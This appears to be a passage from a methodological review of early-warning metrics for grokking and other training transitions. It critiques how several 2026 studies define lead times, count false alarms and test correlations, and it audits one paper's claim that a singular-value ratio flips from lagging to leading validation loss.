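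Averaging can also hide a change. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, simulated how a large gradient in one part of a network spreads to others, and measured how fast the largest cascade grows with network size. The growth exponent was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after. But the networks grokked anywhere between epoch 29 and epoch 3,000, so at most epochs the sample mixed networks from before and after the change. The exponent never clearly crossed 1 when plotted against the epoch. The crossing appeared only when Wang measured each run's time relative to its own grokking epoch.

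Aligning runs in this way helps describe a transition, but it requires knowing when the transition happened, so nobody could do it during training. Wang's exponent also comes from a fit across six network sizes, so no single run has its own exponent or, therefore, its own lead time.

### Leads that come from the criteria

Two curves that change at exactly the same time can still have a lead, if the researcher uses a looser criterion for one of them. Let both the metric and the outcome follow the S-curve

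$$y(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)/w}}$$

where $t_0$ is the midpoint and $w$ the width. The curve reaches a fraction $q$ of its final height at

$$t = t_0 + w\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For $q = 0.1$ the logarithm is −2.2, and for $q = 0.5$ it is 0. A 10% criterion on the metric is therefore met 2.2 widths before a 50% criterion on the outcome. If the outcome criterion is 95% instead, the lead grows to 5.1 widths, or about 1,540 steps for a width of 300 steps.

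This false lead has the same sign in every run, so adding seeds only makes the sign test more significant. Criteria based on a multiple of the starting value can be especially loose. If a metric rises a thousandfold along an S-curve, it reaches ten times its starting value after only 0.9% of the rise. This happens 8.6 curve widths before an identically timed accuracy curve reaches 98%.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) uses a criterion of this type for a metric called the commutator defect. The defect is how far apart the results are when the network is updated on the same two small batches of data in opposite orders. It is large where the loss surface is strongly curved. Its onset is the first measurement that is above 20 and also more than ten times the starting level.

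Xu tested the defect on two tasks. In Dyck, a network tracks how many brackets are open, and in SCAN it turns commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The paper reports grokking steps under two definitions for the same learning rates and seeds:

| Task, seed | Defect onset | Accuracy at least 98%, three times running | Accuracy first at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 2,900 | 600 |
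| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 4,400 | 1,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 2,500 |

The mean lead for Dyck is about 4,700 steps under the strict definition and 800 under the loose one. The definition even changes the order of the seeds. On SCAN, seed 2024 is the last to grok under the strict definition and the first under the loose one. The defect comes before grokking under both, but its lead time means little unless the definition is stated. Xu has a good reason for requiring sustained accuracy, because at a high learning rate one Dyck run first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay there until step 11,900.

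The criterion for detecting a change can also create a lag. Golwala compares ILDR with its value at step 3,000, so the first possible alarm is at step 3,100. ILDR failed to lead in two runs, which had 40% and 50% of the inputs in the training set, but those runs grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so no signal could have led under that rule.

A report should therefore give the lead for several pairs of criteria. It should also try an early, loose criterion on the outcome itself, or on a smoother version of it such as the loss. If this criterion gives as much warning as the internal metric, there is no reason to monitor the internal metric.

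### Markers that always fire early

An event that happens near the start of every run will precede anything the network learns later. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, each on eight tasks at once. The tasks ranged from copying digits to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty, which makes 144 combinations of task, level and model. The internal metric, RankMe, is

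$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is each singular value of the network's activity on a task divided by the sum of them all. It is 1 if the activity varies along one direction only, and $d$ if it varies equally along $d$ directions.

RankMe fell to a minimum and then recovered. At every model size, the minimum came before the network reached 50% accuracy on each of the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication). Billa repeated training with three seeds and found no exception in 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed.

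The collapse came within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size. At the middle level of difficulty, no model learned a hard task before step 2,600. A rule that always raised an alarm at step 1,000 would therefore have had the same perfect record. Billa also sorted tasks by when the networks learned them, so the hard tasks are hard partly by definition. All the models had a learning-rate warm-up of exactly 1,000 steps, which could have influenced when the collapse happened in every run.

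The result also depends on the criterion. When Billa counted a task as learned once the log-probability of the right answer had covered a quarter of its total rise, RankMe's minimum did not come first in any of the hard cases, at any of the five sizes in that comparison. Billa objects that accuracy at that point is still at most 10%, which is a fair reason to prefer the accuracy criterion. Still, the networks had begun to learn the tasks before RankMe reached its minimum.

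Billa estimates that there are about 48 independent observations (eight tasks at six sizes), because the three levels of a task are closely related. This is still an overestimate, since the eight tasks in each run shared one network. The main experiment has six runs, and the three-seed check has 18.

According to Billa, RankMe indicates "whether a particular capability is coming, but not when relative to other tasks". The point about timing fits the data, because among the hard tasks RankMe predicted the order of learning no better than chance. But it is doubtful that RankMe indicates whether a capability is coming, because on a logical deduction task, Pythia-410M went through the same collapse and recovery as Pythia-2.8B, yet its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

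Xu's commutator defect has the same problem on Dyck. At the learning rate in the table, its onset is at step 200 for all three seeds, while sustained grokking occurs between steps 2,900 and 7,500. Xu measures the defect every 100 steps and sets the starting level from the first three measurements, so the onset falls within those three.

Xu also fits a power law to the leads at different learning rates. For SCAN, the lead grows as the grokking step to the power 1.18, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. Xu takes an exponent above 1 to mean that the warning gets proportionally longer in slower runs. But a marker that always fires at step $c$ has a lead of $t - c$, and the exponent of that relationship at any $t$ is

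$$\frac{d\ln(t-c)}{d\ln t} = \frac{t}{t-c} > 1$$

Replacing the 11 measured onsets with a constant 1,000 and repeating the fit gives an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.98. The power law is therefore not evidence that the defect's timing contains information about the timing of grokking.

### Whether the two times vary together

A better test asks whether runs with an early marker also have an early event. Rank the $R$ runs by each event time, let $d$ be the difference between a run's two ranks, and calculate the rank correlation

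$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{R(R^2-1)}$$

A marker that appears at the same step in every run can't be used to rank the runs. The runs should share one configuration, because a lower learning rate delays nearly everything and would create a correlation by itself. The test is weak with few runs, since chance alone would rank three runs perfectly one time in six. At one of the lower learning rates on Dyck, the order is exactly reversed, with onsets at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 followed by grokking at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively.

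For Golwala's eight seeds, the squared rank differences add up to 9.5, so $\rho = 1 - 57/504 = 0.89$. If alarm and grokking times were unrelated, a correlation this high would occur less than 1% of the time. The alarm also improves the forecast. Predicting the average grokking step, 5,100, for every seed gives errors with a standard deviation of 501 steps, while predicting grokking 950 steps after the alarm, the average gap, reduces that to 267. Both standard deviations come from the same runs used to compute the averages, so errors on new runs would probably be somewhat larger.

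Golwala tracked two other signals on the same runs. The total size of the weights crossed its threshold after grokking in every run, by 450 steps on average, but its crossing times rank the runs slightly better than ILDR's do ($\rho = 0.92$). The other signal, a slow average of the gradient from the Grokfast method, raised its alarm before grokking on three seeds and after it on five. All three early alarms came at step 3,100, the earliest possible, and the signal's alarm times have almost no correlation with the grokking steps. To be useful as a warning, a signal needs to come before grokking and rank the runs well.

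In a single-author preprint, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, with the same configuration and different seeds, on a synthetic language in which sequences sometimes repeat. The event is a copying advantage of at least 2 nats at two consecutive measurements, which occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm is the step at which the previous-token score reaches 0.10. It came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event, with a median lead of 975 steps. A loss threshold ranked the events equally well ($\rho = 0.977$), but its median lead was 50 steps. Howe therefore reports rank correlation and lead time together.

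Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight to perform as well as possible, but it still fired 25 steps late in at least one run. Howe had planned to compare the two signals only by rank correlation and reports that this was a mistake.

Howe also checked the copying advantage, which rises slightly before it jumps. The timing of this early rise was uncorrelated with the timing of the event ($\rho = -0.03$), so a looser criterion on the copying advantage would not have replaced the precursor as a predictor. The precursor might still only reflect how fast a run trains in general. This limitation applies to any correlation across seeds, including one found by seed swapping.

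### Counting false alarms

Lead times from successful runs don't show how often a marker fires when nothing follows, and an alarm at step 1 would have the longest lead. Howe therefore trained networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten saw the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few to form induction heads. The precursor raised no alarm in any of the 15.

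Howe then designed a "trap" language to make the precursor fail as a predictor. Attending to the previous token helps with ordinary prediction in this language, so the precursor forms whether or not induction can form. The precursor gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. A combined rule, which also requires the copying advantage to have begun rising at the same measurement, gave no false alarms in these runs. In ten unblocked runs, the combined rule ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

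Across all of Howe's experiments, the suitable version of the alarm never fired in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the rate certified, but zero alarms in $m$ runs is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$, which is 26% for 10 runs and 8.7% for 33. It would take 59 blocked runs without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

Earlier work on the commutator defect shows why such runs matter. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks on four arithmetic operations with three seeds each. The defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking in all 12 runs, for a sign-test p-value of $2^{-12}$. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the networks never learned to generalise. That is well past a threshold of ten times the starting level, so these runs may well have raised an alarm. Xu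 concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The later paper on Dyck and SCAN claims no false positives, but it means only that none of its six control runs grokked, which doesn't rule out alarms in those runs.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, do report lead times and false alarms together. Their program records the log-probability of the right answer for 100 training examples and fits a linear rule to how these values move within a window of training. A large error in the fit suggests that the network is changing in a new way. They tested three alarm rules on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

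| Alarm when the error exceeds | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The looser threshold gives a longer lead and nearly always fires. They had chosen the middle rule in advance, and its median lead has a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. Six of its ten alarms were false. Ten alarms placed at random on these 17 runs would hit at least four grokking runs 28% of the time, so the rule has not clearly done better than chance. On an earlier set of seeds, it detected no grokking runs.

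Wang and colleagues also found that the total size of the weights, when scored over the whole run, almost perfectly distinguished runs that grokked from runs that didn't. But with its threshold set to allow the same rate of false alarms, it raised no alarm in time on the new seeds, so a metric that separates successful runs from failures may still give no advance warning.

The studies made different checks:

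| Study | Runs in which the event never came | Alarms on those runs | Marker and event times compared at one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golwala | None, except two in which Golwala cut the learning rate at the alarm | – | Possible from the published steps |
| Billa | None made for the purpose | – | No |
| Xu | Six without weight decay | Not reported | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 | Reported | No |
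| Howe | 33 built to fail | Reported | Yes |

### Forecasting new runs

A forecast should give a range of steps, and the researcher should test that range on runs that were not used to set it. Howe used split-conformal calibration, which sets the width of the range from the errors on the calibration runs. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the range must extend to the $\lceil 0.9 \times 16 \rceil = 15$th smallest error, which is the largest. This gave a forecast of 975 steps after the alarm, plus or minus about 150, which was right for all 15 remaining seeds.

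Howe then finalized the rule, published it in a code repository and applied it once to new runs. The event fell inside the range in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language. Howe did not register the rule with an outside body, but the repository's history should show whether the rule came before the results.

The alarm's lead over the event did not stay fixed when training speed changed. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the event. A new rule predicted that the event would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right in 5 of 5 runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. This test was easier because the new range is wider, at 1,375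 steps instead of 300 for an alarm at step 5,500. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

Howe's earlier work on grokking shows why the final test needs new runs. In validation, one label-free metric gave 34,200 steps of warning of grokking. In the confirmation test, which used criteria registered beforehand, the metric raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the interventions used to speed up or delay grokking, rather than the approach of grokking.

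## A published claim checked step by step

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, March 2026) reports that an internal metric lags validation loss when measured over a short window of training and leads it when measured over a long one. Xu calls this reversal a lag flip. The paper gives enough detail to check most of the steps behind the claim.

### The metric and the two experiments

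An update here means the difference between the weights at two consecutive checkpoints. Xu stacks $W$ consecutive updates as the rows of a matrix, with one column per weight, and calculates its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_W$. These measure how far the updates move the network along each of $W$ perpendicular directions, from most to least. The metric is the ratio of two neighbouring singular values:

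$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{k+1}}$$

If $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ is large, the first two directions each account for much more movement than any other. If it is near 1, there is no clear break after the second direction.

The smaller model has 51 million parameters. Xu trained it on the TinyStories dataset for 10,000 steps with four seeds, saving 51 checkpoints per run, 200 steps apart. Xu gives the length of its weight vector as 163 million, without explaining why that is about three times the parameter count. The larger model is GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Xu reports only one run of it. Its 60 checkpoints, also 200 steps apart, go from step 13,800 to step 25,600. At step 17,800, Xu switched the training data from one collection of web text to another.

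| Model | $W$ | Steps covered | Ratio | Peak lag | Correlation at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51M | 10 | 2,000 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | −1 | −0.738 |
| 51M | 15 | 3,000 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | −2 | −0.089 |
| 51M | 20 | 4,000 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | +1 | −0.547 |
| 51M | 25 | 5,000 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | +4 | −0.150 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 2,000 | $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ | −1 | 0.870 |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 4,000 | $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ | 0 | 0.797 |
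| GPT-2 | 30 | 6,000 | $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ | +2 | 0.882 |

A positive lag means the ratio leads. One lag is 200 steps, so the small model's flip from −1 to +1 is a change of 400 steps, measured with windows of 2,000 and 4,000 steps.

### Which step each window belongs to

Each window's ratio has to be assigned to a single training step. If that step is the window's first checkpoint, changes appear about half a window early, as with a moving average. That is 5 checkpoints for $W=10$, 10 for $W=20$ and 15 for $W=30$. Longer windows would then produce longer leads by themselves, or longer lags if the ratio is assigned to the last checkpoint.

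The choice of label also determines whether a lead could serve as a warning. With first-checkpoint labels, a one-checkpoint lead at $W=20$ means nobody could calculate the ratio until 19 checkpoints after the loss changed.

Xu's definition labels each window by its first update, but the GPT-2 results for $W=10$ fit labels at the end of the window. Xu reports local correlations up to step 25,000, while first-checkpoint labels would stop at step 23,600. Xu also located the largest ratio separately from the odd and even updates in each window, and the two locations disagreed mostly at steps 18,200 to 19,400. This range also fits end labels, because the ten-update windows that include the dataset switch end between steps 17,800 and 19,600.

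For the small model, Xu describes phases from about step 1,000 to step 9,000. That is the range of the window *midpoints* at $W=10$, so the labels for this model could be different.

Xu's other papers don't settle the question. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) uses the 20 updates that end at the current step. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a companion to the audited paper, also defines each window by its last step, but in one experiment it centres the windows on the current step.

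A smaller labelling error could also change the lags. Xu numbers each update by the checkpoint at which it starts. If the code labels a window with the number of its last update, the ratio already uses weights from the next checkpoint. Correcting this would reduce every lag by 1, and the small model's lead at $W=20$ would become 0.

### One jump in the GPT-2 run

When Xu switched datasets, GPT-2's validation loss fell from 3.291 to 3.162 between two checkpoints. Judging by the loss values Xu lists, this drop of 0.129 is about 50 times the average change between other neighbouring checkpoints. Xu doesn't say whether the validation text also changed. If it did, some of the drop comes from measuring the loss on different text.

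Xu subtracts a cubic curve from each series before correlating them. A cubic can't fit a jump between two checkpoints, so the jump stays in the residuals. One jump in each series is then enough to determine the peak lag, which is −1 if the ratio jumps one checkpoint later than the loss.

Xu finds that $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ changes fastest at step 18,000, one checkpoint after the drop in the loss. The lag of −1 at $W=10$ could therefore come entirely from this event. Xu also divided GPT-2's weights into eight groups of layers and found a lag of −1 in seven and −2 in the other, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. These eight results aren't independent confirmations, because every group went through the same switch in the same run.

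The three window lengths may also cover different parts of training. The table assumes that every window has its last checkpoint as its label.

| $W$ | Windows | First and last label | Loss drop in the series? | First window without the switch ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15,800 to 25,600 | Yes | 19,800 |
| 20 | 40 | 17,800 to 25,600 | No | 21,800 |
| 30 | 30 | 19,800 to 25,600 | No | 23,800 |

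Only the $W=10$ series includes the drop, so a change in the peak lag from $W=10$ to $W=30$ could be due to that one large jump. The last column matters because the ratio may change when the switch leaves the window, regardless of the loss. At $W=20$ this happens at step 21,800, just before the loss reaches its minimum at step 22,000.

If Xu instead used first-checkpoint labels, all three series would include the drop, but the labels alone would make the longer windows appear to change earlier. With midpoint labels, the switch could show up in the ratio up to $W/2$ checkpoints before it happened.

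### Choosing the ratio by its correlation with the loss

Xu's definition selects the largest ratio in each window, but for GPT-2 Xu ranked all the ratios by their correlation with the loss and called the highest-ranked, $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$, the correct one. Its correlation of 0.870 is therefore the highest of nine, each already maximised over lags. The ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$, which Xu used for the small model, had the lowest correlation, 0.211.

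The companion paper acknowledges that the two definitions disagree. The largest ratio is usually $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ in GPT-2 and $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ in the small model. Using the largest ratio at $W=10$, the companion paper reports peak lags of 0 for GPT-2 and −5 for the small model, while the audited paper reports −1 for both. A window of ten updates labeled by its end would produce a lag of −5 by itself, but the companion paper attributes the lag to the matrix being "a lagged summary of the trajectory". The data may also differ, since the companion paper counts 41 windows for GPT-2 and 72 for the small model, while the checkpoints in the audited paper allow 50 and 41.

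Xu doesn't give the range of lags scanned, but the reported peaks extend to −5, so a symmetric range has at least 11 lags. If Xu ranked every ratio at each window length for GPT-2, the scans add up as follows.

| Series compared with the loss | Number | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: all ratios at $W=10$, 20 and 30 | 57 | 627 |
| GPT-2: five other metrics at $W=10$ | 5 | 55 |
| GPT-2: two ratios in eight groups of layers | 16 | 176 |
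| 51M: one ratio at $W=15$, 20 and 25 | 3 | 33 |
| 51M: one ratio and one other metric at $W=10$, four seeds | 8 | 88 |
| Total | 89 | 979 |

If no real relationships existed, about 49 of the 979 correlations would still be expected to pass a correct 5% test by chance. Xu reports no correction for the scan, though a maximum statistic could correct for testing all 89 series.

The GPT-2 lag table also switches from $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ at $W=10$ to $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ at the longer windows. This switch does not cause the sign change, because Xu separately gives a lag of −2 for $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ at $W=10$, so the lags for that ratio alone are −2, 0 and +2. The lag increases by 4 checkpoints from $W=10$ to $W=30$. First-checkpoint labels alone would increase it by 10, so they would not fully explain the pattern either.

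In the small model, two of the four rows carry almost no information. Their peak correlations, −0.089 at $W=15$ and −0.150 at $W=25$, come from 36 and 26 windows, for which even the usual uncorrected limits are ±0.33 and ±0.38. The value at $W=15$ is also odd. If −0.089 is the peak, the correlations at all other lags must be even closer to zero. Yet the peaks are −0.738 at $W=10$ and −0.547 at $W=20$, although windows of these lengths share most of their updates with windows of 15. Xu calls $W=15$ a transition zone but doesn't explain why the correlation almost vanishes there.

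### Comparing the four seeds

Xu gives the peak lag for each seed of the small model at $W=10$, both for $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ and for drift speed, which is the length of the average update in the window. The correlations are absolute values.

| | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 149 | Seed 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak lag of the ratio | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Peak lag of drift speed | +1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
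| Correlation for the ratio | 0.738 | 0.497 | 0.296 | 0.185 |
| Correlation for drift speed | 0.711 | 0.366 | 0.666 | 0.273 |

The ratio lags in all four seeds, which gives a one-sided sign-test p-value of 0.063. But two of the four correlations are below 0.31, the uncorrected significance threshold for 41 windows, so their lags mean little. In seed 42, drift speed leads by one checkpoint while the ratio lags by one, although Xu calculates both from the same ten updates.

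The $W=10$ row of the small model's lag table matches seed 42 exactly, which suggests that the whole table comes from that seed. Xu gives no $W=20$ lags for the other three seeds. If so, the reported evidence for a flip comes from one run of each model. Seed 42 also has by far the strongest correlation of the four seeds.

Xu also divides each run into phases. While the ratio is collapsing, its correlation with the loss averages 0.937 over the four seeds. But Xu identifies that phase by the sign of the ratio's slope, so the ratio is falling by definition. The loss also falls during most of training, so the shared downward trend alone could produce this correlation.

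### The Granger tests

Xu ran Granger tests between $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ and the loss in GPT-2. The paper doesn't give the lag orders, but they follow from the other figures. With $n$ windows and lag order $p$, the share of the forecast error that the added series removes is

$$\frac{RSS_0-RSS_1}{RSS_0} = \frac{pF}{pF + n - 3p - 1}$$

At $W=10$ there are 50 windows, and $F = 3.32$ for the ratio predicting the loss. A lag order of 2 gives a reduction of $6.64/(6.64+43)$, or 13.4%, which is the value Xu reports. Orders 1 and 3 would give 6.7% and 19.9%. The same calculation identifies the order in every row below. The last column is the average reduction that unrelated series would give.

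| $W$ | Direction | Implied lag order | $F$ | p-value | Error removed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ratio predicts loss | 2 | 3.32 | 0.046 | 13.4% | 4% |
| 10 | Loss predicts ratio | 2 | 54.4 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 71.7% | 4% |
| 20 | Ratio predicts loss | 1 | 11.2 | 0.002 | 23.8% | 3% |
| 20 | Loss predicts ratio | 4 | 2.22 | 0.093 | 24.8% | 13% |
| 30 | Ratio predicts loss | 4 | 3.40 | 0.032 | 44.4% | 19% |
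| 30 | Loss predicts ratio | 1 | 10.4 | 0.003 | 28.6% | 4% |

Xu concludes that the direction reverses as the window gets longer. The results for $W=10$ and $W=20$ fit this, but those for $W=30$ do not. At $W=30$, both directions are significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is smaller for the loss predicting the ratio. A Bonferroni correction for the six tests lowers the threshold to 0.0083. At that threshold, the loss predicts the ratio at $W=10$ and $W=30$, and the ratio predicts the loss only at $W=20$. The lag table, however, shows a different ratio leading by two checkpoints at $W=30$.

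The two directions are hard to compare because their tests use different lag orders. At $W=20$, including past values of either series reduces the error in forecasting the other by about a quarter. Only the first result is significant, because its test used one past value and the second used four. At $W=30$ the orders are reversed. If Xu chose the order separately for each test, the p-values also need a correction for that choice.

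The very strong result at $W=10$ probably reflects the dataset switch. The loss drops at step 17,800 and the ratio changes fastest at step 18,000, so the previous value of the loss "predicts" the largest change in the ratio.

Overlapping windows make all six p-values doubtful. Consecutive windows share all but one of their updates, so the ratio is bound to be strongly autocorrelated. GPT-2's 59 updates contain five non-overlapping windows of 10, two of 20 and only one of 30. At $W=30$, all 30 windows include the update from step 19,600 to step 19,800. The reported figures are also consistent with undifferenced series, since differencing would have left one fewer row in each regression.

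### Whether the ratio contains more than the loss

Xu also tested whether the ratio contains information that the loss does not. Xu regressed the ratio on the loss and checked whether the residual still predicted the loss. It did, with p-values from 0.007 to 0.027.

This check doesn't work as intended. If the first regression uses only the loss at the same checkpoint, the residual is $e_t = x_t - a - b\,y_t$. A Granger regression already contains the past of $y$, so adding the past of $e$ gives exactly the same fit, and the same $F$ statistic, as adding the past of $x$.

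Xu's reported figures instead suggest that the first regression also used one or two earlier values of the loss. With one, the residual at the previous checkpoint is

$$e_{t-1} = x_{t-1} - a - b_0\,y_{t-1} - b_1\,y_{t-2}$$

The implied Granger regression has lag order 1, so it contains $y_{t-1}$ but not $y_{t-2}$. The residual may therefore improve the forecast just by supplying an older value of the loss.

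Combining two metrics gave an even stronger result at $W=10$. The largest ratio minus 1, together with a measure of how many directions the updates use, removed 89.5% of the error in forecasting the loss, which is suspiciously good. Unless the loss measurements were very noisy, most of that error should come from the checkpoint where the loss dropped by 0.129, and no earlier measurement could have predicted Xu's decision to switch datasets. Either the added coefficients (six, judging by the reported figures) happened to fit that one checkpoint, or mislabelling put later updates into the metrics' "past" values, for which the one-checkpoint error described earlier would be enough.

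### Xu's cautions and later results

Xu warns that the Granger tests have little power with about 50 checkpoints and that readers should interpret the p-values cautiously. Xu also states that, for GPT-2, the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly. These cautions appear in the discussion but not in the abstract, which reports the reversal.

The data do support some weaker claims. In all four seeds of the small model, $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ rises, levels off and then collapses at around step 7,500 (±300). The loss stabilises within 200 steps after the collapse, but the checkpoints are too far apart to establish which change came first. In GPT-2, the ratio changes within 200 to 400 steps of the dataset switch.

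The data also suggest that no single lag describes the whole GPT-2 run. Over stretches of seven checkpoints, the correlation between the ratio and the loss is about −0.95 before the switch, 0.83 after it and −0.75 once the model starts to overfit. Correlations over seven points are often extreme by chance, but if the relationship really changed sign, one cross-correlation for the whole run would be misleading.

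The later work on the flip is also by Xu. In the companion paper, Xu repeats the small model's lags of −1 and +1 and says that a larger window makes the ratio a leading indicator because it averages over more steps. But averaging over more of the past normally delays a metric.

*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tests window length more cleanly, though in a different setting. Xu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 71, with 15 seeds that grokked and 15 controls without weight decay that did not. Each window ends at the current epoch, and a steep rise in a similar ratio triggers an alarm. At $W=20$, the alarm fired in all 15 grokking runs and none of the controls, but a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%.

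Xu repeated this with other window lengths on three seeds:

| $W$ | Alarm in grokking runs (epoch) | Alarms in control runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144, 149, 153 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 347 in one run, none in two | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 173, 173, 174 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 | 180, 180, 180 | 0 of 3 |

Lengthening the window from 20 to 30 updates delayed the alarm by about 7 epochs, close to the 5-epoch shift in the window's midpoint. This contradicts the general explanation that longer windows turn the ratio into a leading indicator, though they might still do so in language models, where the outcome is a slowly changing loss. The alarm also failed in all 15 grokking runs when Xu replaced the network's squaring function with ReLU, a more common choice.

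### The reanalysis that would settle the claim

Most of the uncertainty could be resolved without training anything. In order of cost, the steps are:

1. **Read the code.** Xu links to a public repository, which may show how the program labels windows, how many lags it scans, how it chooses lag orders and whether the validation text changed. Both lag tables should then use the last checkpoint in each window as its label.

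2. **Recalculate the lags on one stretch of training.** Xu's method computes the dot products between all pairs of updates, and these are enough to rebuild a window of any length in seconds. For GPT-2, using only updates after the switch leaves 20 windows at $W=20$, ending at steps 21,800 to 25,600. The $W=10$ windows with the same end points, and the same ratio, would make a fair comparison. There are too few updates left to include $W=30$.

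3. **Measure the delay that the window causes.** The length of each single update comes from the same dot products and has a definite time. Scanning the ratio against it, in place of the loss, would show how the peak lag changes with $W$ when the loss isn't involved. If the lag rises from −1 to +1 here too, the flip probably comes from the window.

4. **Use all four existing seeds.** The missing lags at $W=20$ would show whether the flip occurs outside seed 42. Seed swapping could then test whether the ratio and the loss are linked within a run, with a smallest possible p-value of 0.042. A flip in all four seeds would still only give 0.063 in a sign test.

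5. **Train more small models.** Five new seeds are the minimum for a sign test at the 5% level, with the ratio, window lengths and direction fixed beforehand. A lead of 200 steps needs checkpoints at most 67 steps apart, so saving every 50 steps would be suitable. Adding four consecutive updates together recovers Xu's 200-step updates, which keeps the meaning of $W$ the same.

6. **Repeat the GPT-2 fine-tuning.** Several runs could start from the same pretrained checkpoint, some with no change of dataset and others with the change at a randomly chosen step. This would separate the effect of the switch from any continuing link between the ratio and the loss. Xu ran the original 7,800 fine-tuning steps on an Apple M4 Max chip, so the cost would be moderate. New pretraining runs would cost far more, and only a claim about pretraining would need them.
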